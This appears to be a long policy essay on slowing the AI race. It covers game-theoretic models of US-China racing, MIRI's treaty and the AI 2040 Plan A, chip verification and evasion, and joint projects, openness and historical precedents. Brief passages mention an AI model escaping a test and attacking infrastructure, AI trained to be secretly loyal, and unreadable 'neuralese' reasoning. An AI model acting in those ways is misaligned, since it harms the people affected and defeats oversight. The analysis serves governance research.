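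- In Preemption, both countries race, because they fear losing more than they fear a catastrophe.
- In Trust, each country will pause if it expects the other to pause, and race if it expects the other to race.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake.
- In Safe Harmony, a catastrophe looks so bad that both pause.

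The size of the lead affects which world the countries are in. The formulas give these ranges of C when the winner takes everything, on a scale where racing is worth as much as an extra lead of 0.15:

| Lead | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | None | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | None | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | None | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

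A larger lead makes a joint pause harder to reach, because the follower has less to lose by gambling. But once the follower is frightened enough to pause, a larger lead makes the pause more secure, because the leader has little reason to break it. This partly supports both Anthropic, which wants to negotiate from far ahead, and Salib, who thinks China will refuse to stay in second place.

The countries can also move between worlds if winning becomes less valuable or less certain. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, perhaps because the winner promises to share the benefits, level countries reach the Trust world when C is 0.8 instead of 1.6. Doubling the uncertainty about who would win a race has about the same effect.

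A leader who thinks human extinction is much worse than losing to a rival would easily pass the cutoff of 1.6. For someone who puts the risk of racing at 5% instead of 15%, the cutoff rises to 2.9. The model also makes pausing look unusually attractive, because it assumes that if both countries pause, one of them still builds superintelligence safely and each has the same chance of winning as before. A real moratorium might produce no superintelligence for decades.

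Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite opinion polls, warnings from experts, and the AI safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. This is evidence of concern, but it doesn't show that leaders fear a catastrophe more than they fear losing the race. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which wants to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

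### Two designs for an agreement

The two fullest designs are a proposed agreement that Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025, and Plan A, the deal at the centre of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. The MIRI agreement would stop AI progress before AI can automate AI research. Plan A would let AI improve slowly under supervision, pause development when AI matches top human experts, and later continue to superintelligence.

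| | MIRI's agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| When it starts | As soon as governments are willing, in stages | 2029 |
| How long progress stops | Until superintelligence is safe to build, possibly decades | 2035 to 2040 |
| Training | Banned above 10²⁴ operations, and approval needed above 10²² | Only in audited data centres |
| Research on better algorithms | Banned if it leads towards superintelligence | Allowed, but developers must publish it |
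| Chips | No more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites | Inspectors count them, and the total keeps growing |
| Response to a serious breach | Sanctions, then disruption of the project | Destruction of the data centres if the deal collapses |

MIRI's training limit of 10²⁴ operations is a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53 and about a quarter of the computation DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. By a rough calculation, sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take two to four years to reach the limit, so a small group could not quickly break it in secret.

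Scher and colleagues warn that limits on training are not enough once a system exists that can automate much of AI research, because people could use it to find better algorithms. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. An agreement signed now might therefore also have to restrict how people use today's models.

America and China could not sustain either agreement alone for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only those two countries stopped, the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years. They expect most other countries to join if both superpowers apply pressure and offer benefits such as access to AI.

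The AI Futures Project has some sympathy for a complete halt but fears it would collapse within a decade or so and start another race. If an agreement won't last, people may do better to spend the time studying stronger models under supervision. MIRI's design is better if an agreement can last and stronger models would add more danger than knowledge. The choice therefore depends partly on the earlier dispute over how much researchers can learn about safety from stronger models.

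### How would inspectors check?

Both designs rely on governments declaring their chips and data centres. A declaration can be false, but it makes cheating easier to prove, because any undeclared large AI data centre is a breach, whatever it is used for.

Inspectors then have to count the chips. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), they could immediately start visiting data centres to do this and installing cameras to check that no chips leave. Chips that report their own location would require fewer visits, but Scher and colleagues think owners could probably get around current versions.

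New chips are easier to track than old ones because few factories can make them. Plan A would require factories, buyers and data centres to register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips. MIRI proposes finding older chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and surprise inspections.

A count of chips shows how much computing a country can do, but not whether it is training a forbidden model or serving customers. *Article VII*, MIRI's commentary on its draft treaty, compares monitoring the chips to nuclear safeguards. It says those safeguards let countries keep nuclear materials if inspectors can confirm that the use is peaceful. The alternative to monitoring is to get rid of the chips.

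Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that governments could verify limits on AI data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They make pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, but the verification they describe still depends on building special hardware and installing it in the data centres.

One approach is to limit how fast chips can exchange data. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange large updates, whereas serving customers mostly involves short messages. Inspectors could limit each rack of chips to 10 megabytes a second. At that speed, a full update to a model with a trillion parameters would take about 28 hours to send. Compressing the updates makes this limit less effective. A rough estimate based on an existing compression method suggests that training would be only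 about ten times slower, though nobody has shown that the method works for such a large model.

A stricter approach is to check samples of the work itself. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which devices on the network cables record what goes in and out. The operator must commit to its records before inspectors choose which to check. The inspectors then rerun the chosen computations on isolated machines.

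If inspectors rerun one computation in a thousand, chosen at random, a cheat who runs 1,000 forbidden computations has a 37% chance of escaping detection. After 5,000, the chance is below 1%. Rerunning one in a thousand might take only about 1% of the data centre's computing power, even if each check takes ten times as much computing as the original. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that checks must be this detailed because the total amount of training compute reveals too little about what a country is doing.

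The inspectors might learn company secrets from these checks. Engineers could physically isolate the checking machines so that only about a kilobit a second leaks out, perhaps for less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. At that rate, stealing a trillion-parameter model would take about 250 years, but stealing a page describing a new training method would take less than a minute.

Cryptographic proofs could show that a computation followed the rules without revealing what it was. In one small experiment, producing such a proof took over a million times as much computing as the computation itself. Checking only a tiny sample could make this practical, but engineers haven't yet shown that it works at the scale of a real data centre. Plan A avoids part of the problem by making AI research public, though customers' private data would still need protection.

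### What could a country hide?

The AI Futures Project estimates that if China started a year before the deal, it could secretly divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% range) without giving America clear evidence of cheating. This assumes that both countries act competently. The central estimate is equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s. Inspectors might still discover the diversion later.

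A secret project might be slow even with 1.5 million chips. *AI 2040* imagines a world with the equivalent of about 200 million H100s in early 2029, half of them used for AI research. The secret project would have 1.5% as much research compute as everyone else combined. If quadrupling compute doubles the pace, as Gan assumes, the project would move about an eighth as fast as a programme that used all the other research compute. It could move faster if its researchers had better algorithms.

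New algorithms are the hardest thing to check, because a few people can invent one without a data centre. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would then allow models as capable as those that needed 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations at the start. A single invention can also bring more than a year's reduction at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

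This is why MIRI proposes banning the research as well as large training runs. It also proposes interviewing the people able to do such research, probably thousands or tens of thousands, and protecting whistleblowers among them. These methods might uncover an organised programme, but they could not prove that nobody had kept a discovery secret.

Plan A has a different weakness. Companies would publish their methods so inspectors could see more, but a secret project could read those methods too. To limit this risk, Plan A aims to improve models mainly by using more compute, which is harder to copy than an algorithm.

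### Why an agreement has a clock

Detecting a breach helps only if the other country has time to respond. Gan calculates how long that would remain true during a pause between a leader and a follower.

In his example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, before paying for monitoring. If both race, each gets 1.0. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but if its rival discovers this in time and restarts, both countries are back in the race and get 1.0. With a probability p of discovery in time, cheating doesn't pay if

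3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p ≤ 2.5,

which means that p must be at least 32%.

Each country gains only 1.5 from the pause, so neither will spend more than that on monitoring. At the monitoring cost Gan assumes, that amount gives inspectors a 32% chance of discovery only if they have at least 6.9 months. They have as long as the follower would need to catch up with the paused leader, which is 12 months at the start of the pause.

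Both countries keep adding chips while they wait, so a secret programme that starts later can move faster. The catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two, although the leader is still just as far ahead. It falls below 6.9 months in month 18.9, and after that the agreement is no longer worth the monitoring it requires.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
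|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equally good safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower relies less on copying, with 41% of its progress coming from the leader instead of 81% | 2.5 |
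| The countries are level, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

Matched safety research makes the pause safer, which gives both countries more reason to keep it. In the example, with cheaper monitoring, the agreement lasts almost the full 36 months of the pause. After month 31.8, the leader would restart on schedule before a cheating follower could catch up.

Gan's results depend heavily on the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, which he chose for illustration. His example gives a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race and 10% if both pause. In his main takeoff scenario, the figures are 80% and about 2%. Racing is so dangerous in that scenario that the leader would at first rather fall behind than restart, and the follower knows this, so the threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research. Cooperation then holds only until month 10.4. If the chance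 of catastrophe in a race is only 28%, the agreement ends almost at once because neither country gains enough from it to justify the cost of monitoring.

A 32% chance of discovery also means that a country that cheated would probably get away with it. A government might refuse to rely on the other side's calculations and insist on a 90% chance of discovery. At the start of the pause, this would take six times as much monitoring and cost more than three times what the agreement is worth to either country. Cheap verification would therefore be even more valuable than Gan's main results suggest.

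Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, more than three times as long as cooperation holds in Gan's main example. Extrapolating his half-price case to a longer pause suggests that cooperation would end around month 37. Plan A would also publish research that helps the follower catch up, and in Gan's model cooperation ends sooner when the two sides are equal.

A pause at the level of top human experts also leaves inspectors less time. The AI Futures Project expects that superintelligence could follow only two months later if development continued at full speed. If a two-month sprint were enough to win, inspectors would need to discover it within weeks.

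Gan's catch-up time shrinks only as research capacity grows, so capping the number of chips would stop it from shrinking. Plan A instead adds chips to the monitored data centres so that any secret project has a smaller share of the total. That makes hidden cheating less dangerous, but it gives a country more computing power if it openly breaks the agreement and takes over the data centres on its own soil.

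### Threatening to destroy data centres

Plan A therefore puts the data centres where their owners can't easily keep them. In the scenario, China builds new ones in Canada and America builds them in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces could quickly seize the Chinese machines, so China would destroy them first. America would likewise destroy its own machines in Mongolia. The Project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction.

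Countries could make a similar threat without a treaty. A government that feared a rival's superintelligence could hack the rival's training runs or bomb its data centres. Supporters of this idea, known as mutual assured AI malfunction, think the threat would discourage every country from racing for dominance. MIRI's agreement keeps sabotage as a last resort, after diplomacy and sanctions.

Gan's example shows why the threat might help. If a country caught cheating ended up with 0 instead of 1.0, a 22% chance of discovery would be enough to deter it. Inspectors would then need only 4.4 months, and cooperation would hold until about month 31 instead of month 18.9. This calculation assumes that the other country would really attack, and it leaves out the harm from any war that followed.

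Bombing data centres to enforce an agreement could do enormous harm. A nuclear power might respond as it would to any other attack on its territory. The attacker might also be wrong about the breach, because from outside, a large training run for a medical model looks much like one for a superintelligence. A country that expected its rival's data centres to become harder to hit might attack before it had good evidence of a breach.

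Sabotage might also fail, because destroying a data centre doesn't destroy copies of the model elsewhere or what the researchers know. Countries that expected attacks would have a reason to bury their data centres or spread them out, which would also make inspection harder.

Putting data centres abroad makes destroying them less likely to start a war, because each owner destroys its own property. But by the late 2030s, hospitals, factories and armies might depend on those machines. A government might hesitate to destroy them, and its rival might count on that. The researcher Tom Davidson compares the extra chips to "dry tinder" because, if the agreement failed and the machines survived, both countries could restart the race with far more compute than before.

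### Is Plan A really a deal?

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes letting the public see how companies train AI, but calls Plan A half a deal because the plan explains in detail how governments would see what everyone is doing but gives them no procedure for deciding what to allow. The Project's answer is roughly that countries would discuss anything that worried them and perhaps agree to ban it.

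This could be a serious gap. America and China might disagree about whether a training run is dangerous, and unless they had settled beforehand what happens in a deadlock, the company could carry on. MIRI's agreement would have an executive council led by the two countries, which could also deadlock, but the agreement's ban on large training runs would stay in force until both countries agreed to lift it.

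Some critics fear that Plan A would leave the world worse off if it failed. A few companies might be able to build superintelligence soon, but after years of public research, dozens might be able to. The Project wants many companies to catch up because this makes it harder for one of them to seize power. That aim is reasonable while the deal lasts, but if it ended, a race among dozens of companies would be harder to stop than today's race.

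Others object that tracking chips would require a surveillance state. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that governments have long made ordinary industries register and accept inspections. The comparison works well for factories and data centres but less well for MIRI's ban on research, which would require governments to watch what individual scientists work on. Scher and colleagues admit governments could abuse such powers, but think an unrestricted race is more likely to end with a handful of people in control.

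The biggest doubt about Plan A may be political. Scott Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* that America makes only good choices in the scenario, while other countries behave as they normally would. He describes the plan as a "floor", meaning that anyone who proposes a different policy should be able to show that it leads to an outcome at least as good. The Project recommends Plan A but does not predict it, and expects strong opposition from the leading AI companies.

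Waiting might make a deal more popular, because people will see more of what AI can do. But Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, points out that secret projects become much more dangerous once AI can automate research. In that scenario, the deal begins only about a year before AI can automate AI engineering.

### What America and China have agreed so far

In May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing and agreed to new talks on AI safety. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials supported them partly because the talks could reveal China's advances and weaknesses. That gives America a selfish reason to talk even if it doesn't expect a treaty.

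During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the US and Chinese leaders agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a hotline for AI incidents. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*, economic officials had already met in New York to discuss how to share information about risks and warn each other of threats.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China called them an "AI Dialogue". Trump calls AI in general "super intelligence", so the White House's name doesn't mean that the two countries are negotiating over AI that far exceeds human ability. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that their militaries will also improve crisis communications, but that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

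In November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted America to keep its lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In terms of Roussel and colleagues' model, Trump seemed to fear losing the race more than he feared a catastrophe.

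Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than a 2024 agreement between Xi and Joe Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. The new agreement would be hard to verify, because a software update could remove the human from the decision.

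The hotline could be useful even without a treaty. If an American model escaped during a test and attacked a Chinese power company, a quick warning might persuade China that the attack was an accident. But a country secretly breaking an agreement wouldn't report it on the hotline. The day before the Shenzhen summit began, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the hotline or what would happen after an alert.

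None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI. The Institute for Progress wants America to use the dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability, and to prepare ways to verify compliance. The countries could begin by testing inspection equipment at one data centre each, without either having to slow down.

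## Would one joint project, or open research, be safer than rival companies?

Most of the rules and treaties described so far leave the developers as rivals, so each would still gain by secretly exceeding the limits. Two other proposals are more drastic and would remove that temptation. The rivals could merge into one project, which would have no domestic competitors, or they could publish their research as they go, so that nobody could get ahead.

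### Four designs for joining forces

A national project needs no treaty. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether such a project is wise but proposes ways to make it safer. The president might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct scarce supplies and force companies to accept defence contracts. By taking most of the advanced chips, the project could end private frontier training without nationalising any company, though it is unclear whether the courts and Congress would allow this. Congress could give a board of technical experts the legal authority to refuse any new training run.

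Other designs copy CERN, the European physics laboratory. CERN's member states own it, fund it in proportion to their national income, and have one vote each. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage describes a "CERN for AI" as a single civilian project that pools the resources of many countries and companies. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes Hassabis as saying his dream was for developers to collaborate scientifically as AGI approached.

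Some proposed joint projects would add a competitor rather than remove one. The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* proposes a European laboratory with one hub for researchers, up to five for computing, and private money only after careful screening. The centre's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* presents the laboratory as perhaps the EU's last chance to catch up with foreign developers. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) cites the precedent of Airbus, which European governments created to compete with American planemakers.

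In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar prefer a commercial model. America and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 to run the world's communications satellites. Members invested money, paid to use the system and shared the returns. America began with 60.1% of the votes, but important decisions needed another 12.5%, so it had to win over some Europeans. An American company managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites. Intelsat covered every inhabited continent within five years.

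MacAskill turns this into a detailed plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The nine founders would be America, seven allies that share its intelligence or supply its chip industry, and New Zealand. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more companies to do the work. America would hold 52% of the votes, so it could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or changing its goals, would take two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, so America would need at least five other founders to agree. MacAskill's examples of major decisions don't include how fast to train stronger models, so America might be able to decide that alone.

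OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that governments could create one project for existing efforts to join, or that developers could agree to limit how much AI capability grows each year. It also proposed an international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, to inspect the most powerful projects, order audits and restrict deployment. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers a similar agency but assumes that AI progress will keep depending heavily on computing power. If progress depended more on better algorithms, inspectors would find dangerous projects harder to spot.

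| | Who owns it | Who pays | Who decides | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National project | The US government, or companies under contract to it | US taxpayers | Government officials and the expert board | Internal auditors and a separate risk team |
| Laboratory run like CERN | Member states | Member states | Member states, with one vote each | Auditors whom the member states appoint |
| Intelsat for AGI | Countries and companies that buy shares | The shareholders | Countries, with votes in proportion to their shares | The founders, who can all shut down the data centres |
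| OpenAI's agency, without a joint project | Companies keep their own models | Companies pay for development, but the proposal names no funder for the agency | Companies, within the agency's limits | The agency's inspectors |

### What would a merger gain?

Gan's formula calculates how much safety a racing company demands in return for a month's delay. Its contest term depends on the number of rivals and is zero when there is only one company, leaving only the 0.25% cost of getting the company's money a month later. The merged company would therefore choose the same pace as three companies under the common rule that suits them best, with a 6% probability of catastrophe.

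Merging the companies to end their race helps much less if a race with China replaces it. A government that merged them to beat China would have more reason to hurry than delayed profits. If it thought that each month of delay reduced the project's value by 8.3%, it would go exactly as fast as the three racing companies in Gan's model.

Safety researchers would benefit from a joint project because they could all study the strongest model and share their findings. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes giving each approach to alignment its own team, since nobody knows which will work. That would preserve some of the variety that a merger might destroy.

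Pooling chips could also lengthen America's lead and leave more time to stop near the end of development. MacAskill supports funding training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. He accepts that AGI would arrive sooner because he thinks being able to stop and start development matters more. But if the project failed to stop, it would have brought the danger forward without gaining the benefit of a pause.

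Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that merging AI companies into one project probably wouldn't reduce racing much. Regulation could slow separate companies too, and teams inside one project might still race each other. Competition also has some benefits, such as giving companies a reason to look for faults in each other's systems.

### The case against a single project

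The main objection to a joint project is that whoever controlled it might become too powerful for anyone to remove. The project could keep its best models for itself, because no competitor would force it to sell them. Its leaders could also train the AI to be secretly loyal to them while appearing to serve everyone, and few outsiders would have the skill and access to find out. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice.

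Good rules could reduce this danger, for example by letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. But Forethought points out that the project could abandon such rules later, whereas competing companies have to sell good products to survive.

In MacAskill's design, several governments would have to cooperate to abuse the system. Each founding country would hold part of the encrypted model, and its leaders would have access to a switch that shuts down the data centres. These measures matter more than the votes, because half of the data centres would be in America, where American troops could seize them.

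With a single project, one theft could also expose the best model, and one mistaken safety judgement would affect all Western frontier AI. A government could guard one project more closely than several, but spies would try harder to get in. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that American data centres already rely on Chinese components, many of which China could tamper with.

A merged project would also weaken outside criticism. Anthropic's objections to OpenAI's perplexity proposal, for example, might have stayed internal. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a channel for staff complaints that has the power to settle them, and an emergency line to leaders like the one American intelligence agencies use. In its first year, the agencies' line cut the time for urgent warnings to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. Faster warnings don't help if leaders ignore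 them, as OpenAI's executives reportedly did before the 2026 attacks.

China might respond to a merger of the American companies by speeding up, stealing more or blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from. American leaders might also find it politically harder to pause if they had merged the companies to win a race. The Soviet Union's rival to Intelsat stayed small, but this is weak evidence about how China would respond, because the Soviet Union was behind in communications satellites and an American lead in them didn't threaten its survival.

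Forethought argued in 2024 that a single Western project is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power, but stressed how uncertain this conclusion is. MacAskill tentatively thinks an international project is the best feasible option. Much of the difference comes from who would be in charge, since the objection about concentrated power is strongest when one country controls everything.

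### What if companies published everything?

In one version of his model, Gan supposes that every company publishes its capability findings immediately, so that all of them work from one shared frontier. The companies then slow to the coordinated pace, because extra research by one company advances its rivals as much as itself and so doesn't improve its chance of winning the prize.

Publication also removes the hazard externality. When three companies share one frontier, a company that speeds up alone saves a third as much time, and adds a third as much hazard, as all three would by speeding up together. It therefore faces the same trade-off between danger and benefit as it would if it were choosing a common rule for all three.

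In this version, three companies that share their discoveries advance no faster than one company using the same share of its compute. If their discoveries didn't overlap at all, tripling the research behind the frontier would raise the pace by 73%. Under ideal openness they would make up for this by doing less research, but real openness would leave them with reasons to do more:

- Delays. If companies published six months late, a discovery would still bring a head start of up to six months. In Gan's contest, six months improves a company's odds against each rival by 57%.
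- Withheld work. Companies could publish routine findings and keep the best ones. Even if they published everything, a company with more chips could still get ahead.
- Foreign rivals. Gan leaves them out of this calculation. In the simplified model of a leader and a follower, doubling the speed at which ideas spread would cut the time needed to catch a stopped leader from 12 months to about eight.
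- Misuse. Gan counts misalignment, not deliberate harm. A published training method is useful only to people with enough chips, but a published model may let anyone who can run it strip out its safeguards.

### Would openness make it impossible to stop?

Bostrom reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He argued that if everyone has the same algorithms, the race is close and the leader can't pause without losing its place. He imagined a system that needs six months of work on its controls after the rest of it is finished. A developer with a year's lead could do that work and still be first, but one with a week's lead would be overtaken if it did.

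The more developers there are near the frontier, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards. Suppose each has a 5% chance of doing so, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is then 14% with three developers and 79% with 30.

Gan and Bostrom mainly differ over whether developers keep sharing their research to the end. In Gan's scenario, companies keep publishing until the takeoff period is over, so a company that continues while the others pause gains no advantage. In Bostrom's example, a reckless developer could use everyone else's research, add the last step in private and keep the result. Openness therefore ends the race only if developers can't stop sharing when they would benefit most from doing so. Bostrom does recognise the effect Gan describes, since he thinks developers who expect to share the benefits have less reason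 to put speed before safety.

He also expects outsiders to help more with safety than with capability. A developer soon finds out if its AI can't do a task, but can fool itself for much longer about whether the AI is safe. His advice depends on what developers publish:

- Safety methods. He thinks sharing them is clearly good, as long as this doesn't reveal too much else.
- Goals and governance. Publishing these builds trust and favours projects with widely attractive aims.
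- Current and expected capabilities. This helps society prepare but may intensify the race.
- Code and science. Sharing them is less risky early on than near the end. But a developer that can stop publishing later hasn't made a believable promise to share.

### Open research with locked-up models

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* combines openness with a treaty that slows everyone down, so pausing wouldn't depend on one developer having a lead and would remain possible even after dozens of companies had caught up.

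The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* proposes doing frontier research openly, on campuses that house several companies' data centres. The public could see the code, the experiments and the AI systems' written reasoning, and anyone could rent computing time there to run tests. The models would stay locked inside, and a limit of about one megabyte a second on outgoing data would make them harder to steal. A thief using the whole connection could still copy out a trillion-parameter model in about 12 days, so the plan also calls for a public record of everything that leaves.

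The plan gives the example of "neuralese", in which an AI reasons in a form that people can't read. Each company now has a reason to study it in case a rival does so first. With open research, a company would see any serious attempt by a rival and could copy the results, so it could safely avoid studying neuralese itself.

The Project guesses that about 67% of new algorithmic knowledge would leak to secret projects under full openness. If researchers worked behind a security barrier and auditors published edited reports, about 47% would still leak, mostly because people remember what they have learned. Keeping researchers inside and cutting off their communications would lower this to 14%. These estimates are very rough, and the Project says it lacks security expertise. If they are roughly right, ordinary secrecy protects much less than its supporters might hope.

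*Total research transparency would be nice*, a July 2026 essay by a METR employee, describes how hard it is for outsiders to criticize AI companies' work. METR had to justify in advance why each fact it wanted from the companies mattered, and they could black out parts of what they shared. The writer's friend compared this to checking a building's security by asking whether the owner knows of any unlocked doors. But the essay calls full openness "a very tall order", because companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and America would lose much of its lead. Companies might also avoid safety tests if they couldn't hide embarrassing results.

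### What does the choice depend on?

In Gan's model, a rule on speed that binds every company reduces the danger as much as a merger or ideal openness would, while letting companies keep their independence and secrets. A merger or full publication is therefore worth its extra dangers mainly if governments can't enforce such a rule on separate, secretive companies.

The answer depends partly on how many projects inspectors can watch. A single project would be easiest to watch, but the number of sites may matter more than the number of companies, and Plan A would put several companies on each campus. *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that America and China could trace 98.5% of existing chips. If so, inspectors might be able to watch dozens of registered companies, and the harder problem would be groups using the untraced chips.

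Published research would help those groups, but how much depends on the compute they would need. If a dangerous model took 10²⁶ operations to train and published methods cut this a hundredfold, sixteen H100 chips could train it in two to four years, by the rough estimate given earlier. Inspectors would struggle to find so few chips. If dangerous models continued to need huge data centres, publishing the methods would be much safer.

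The case for a merger depends on whether people can trust the authority that runs it, including after it has built superintelligence. Intelsat's founders agreed to renegotiate its rules, and when they did, America accepted a 40% cap on its votes. MacAskill wants a similar promise for AGI. But America needed other countries to build or host the ground stations for its satellites. A government that controlled the only superintelligence might not need its partners, and could refuse to renegotiate.

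## Have institutions steered dangerous technologies before, and how quickly?

Governments and scientists have tried to restrain several dangerous technologies, with mixed results. Six well-known attempts show how long it can take to get from a serious warning to a binding rule.

| Technology | Warning | Binding rule | Years between | Who had to agree | How anyone checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
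| Nuclear weapons | Niels Bohr warns Allied leaders, 1944 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970 | 26 | The US, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 others | Inspections of civilian nuclear sites |
| Biological weapons | Geneva Protocol bans their use, 1925 | Convention banning possession, 1975 | 50 | 22 governments, including the same three powers | No inspections |
| Chemicals that destroy ozone | Two chemists publish the theory, 1974 | Montreal Protocol, 1989 | 15 | 11 parties with two thirds of world consumption | National reports and measurements of the air |
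| Recombinant DNA | Scientists' public letter, 1973 | US rules for publicly funded research, 1976 | 3 | The main US funder of medical research | Grant conditions and local committees |
| Human cloning | Dolly the sheep, 1997 | European protocol, 2001 | 4 | Five countries | National law |
| Editing the genes of embryos | First edited human embryos, 2015 | Chinese criminal law, 2021 | 6 | China's legislature | National law |

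### Nuclear and biological weapons

In June 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control the materials and plants needed to make atomic bombs, and that no country be able to veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union wanted to ban the weapons first and arrange checks afterwards. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, neither side showed any willingness to compromise over the next six months. Ten of the twelve countries on the UN's atomic commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union abstained and could veto it in the Security Council.

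A better plan than the Baruch Plan might have failed too. Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) calls the failure "overdetermined", because the superpowers distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world. In August 1945, Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Andrei Gromyko, who negotiated for the Soviet side, later said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up.

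Later agreements were less ambitious. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons while the others accepted inspections. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Some countries would probably not have built them even without the treaty, because of the cost or because America protected them.

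The number of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,300 in 1986 to about 12,000. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) points out that most of the cuts came in the 1990s, so the end of the Cold War probably explains much of the decline. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026. *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (Knox, 2026) warns that the two countries' deployed forces could double within a few years.

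The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union soon broke it. In 1973, a year after signing, it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug and vaccine company that hid weapons work. It had some forty facilities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat*. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. The authorities blamed bad meat, and Russia's president did not admit the truth until 1992.

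The Convention may even have made the Soviet programme easier to hide. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, says that Western governments closed intelligence desks and cut budgets after agreeing to it. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, before the Convention existed, so the Convention can't explain that decision. The Convention may have strengthened a taboo that discouraged other countries from seeking such weapons, though this is hard to measure.

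### Ozone and genetics

The Montreal Protocol is the clearest success. Countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls, mostly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in refrigerators and spray cans. Consumers had already started to avoid CFC sprays, and the United States banned most of them in 1978, so some of the decline would have happened anyway. But other uses of CFCs were growing. In a NASA-led simulation where production kept rising by 3% a year, two thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065.

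The Protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. When factories in eastern China secretly made a banned CFC in the 2010s, scientists detected the extra gas in the atmosphere. Emissions fell sharply within a few years.

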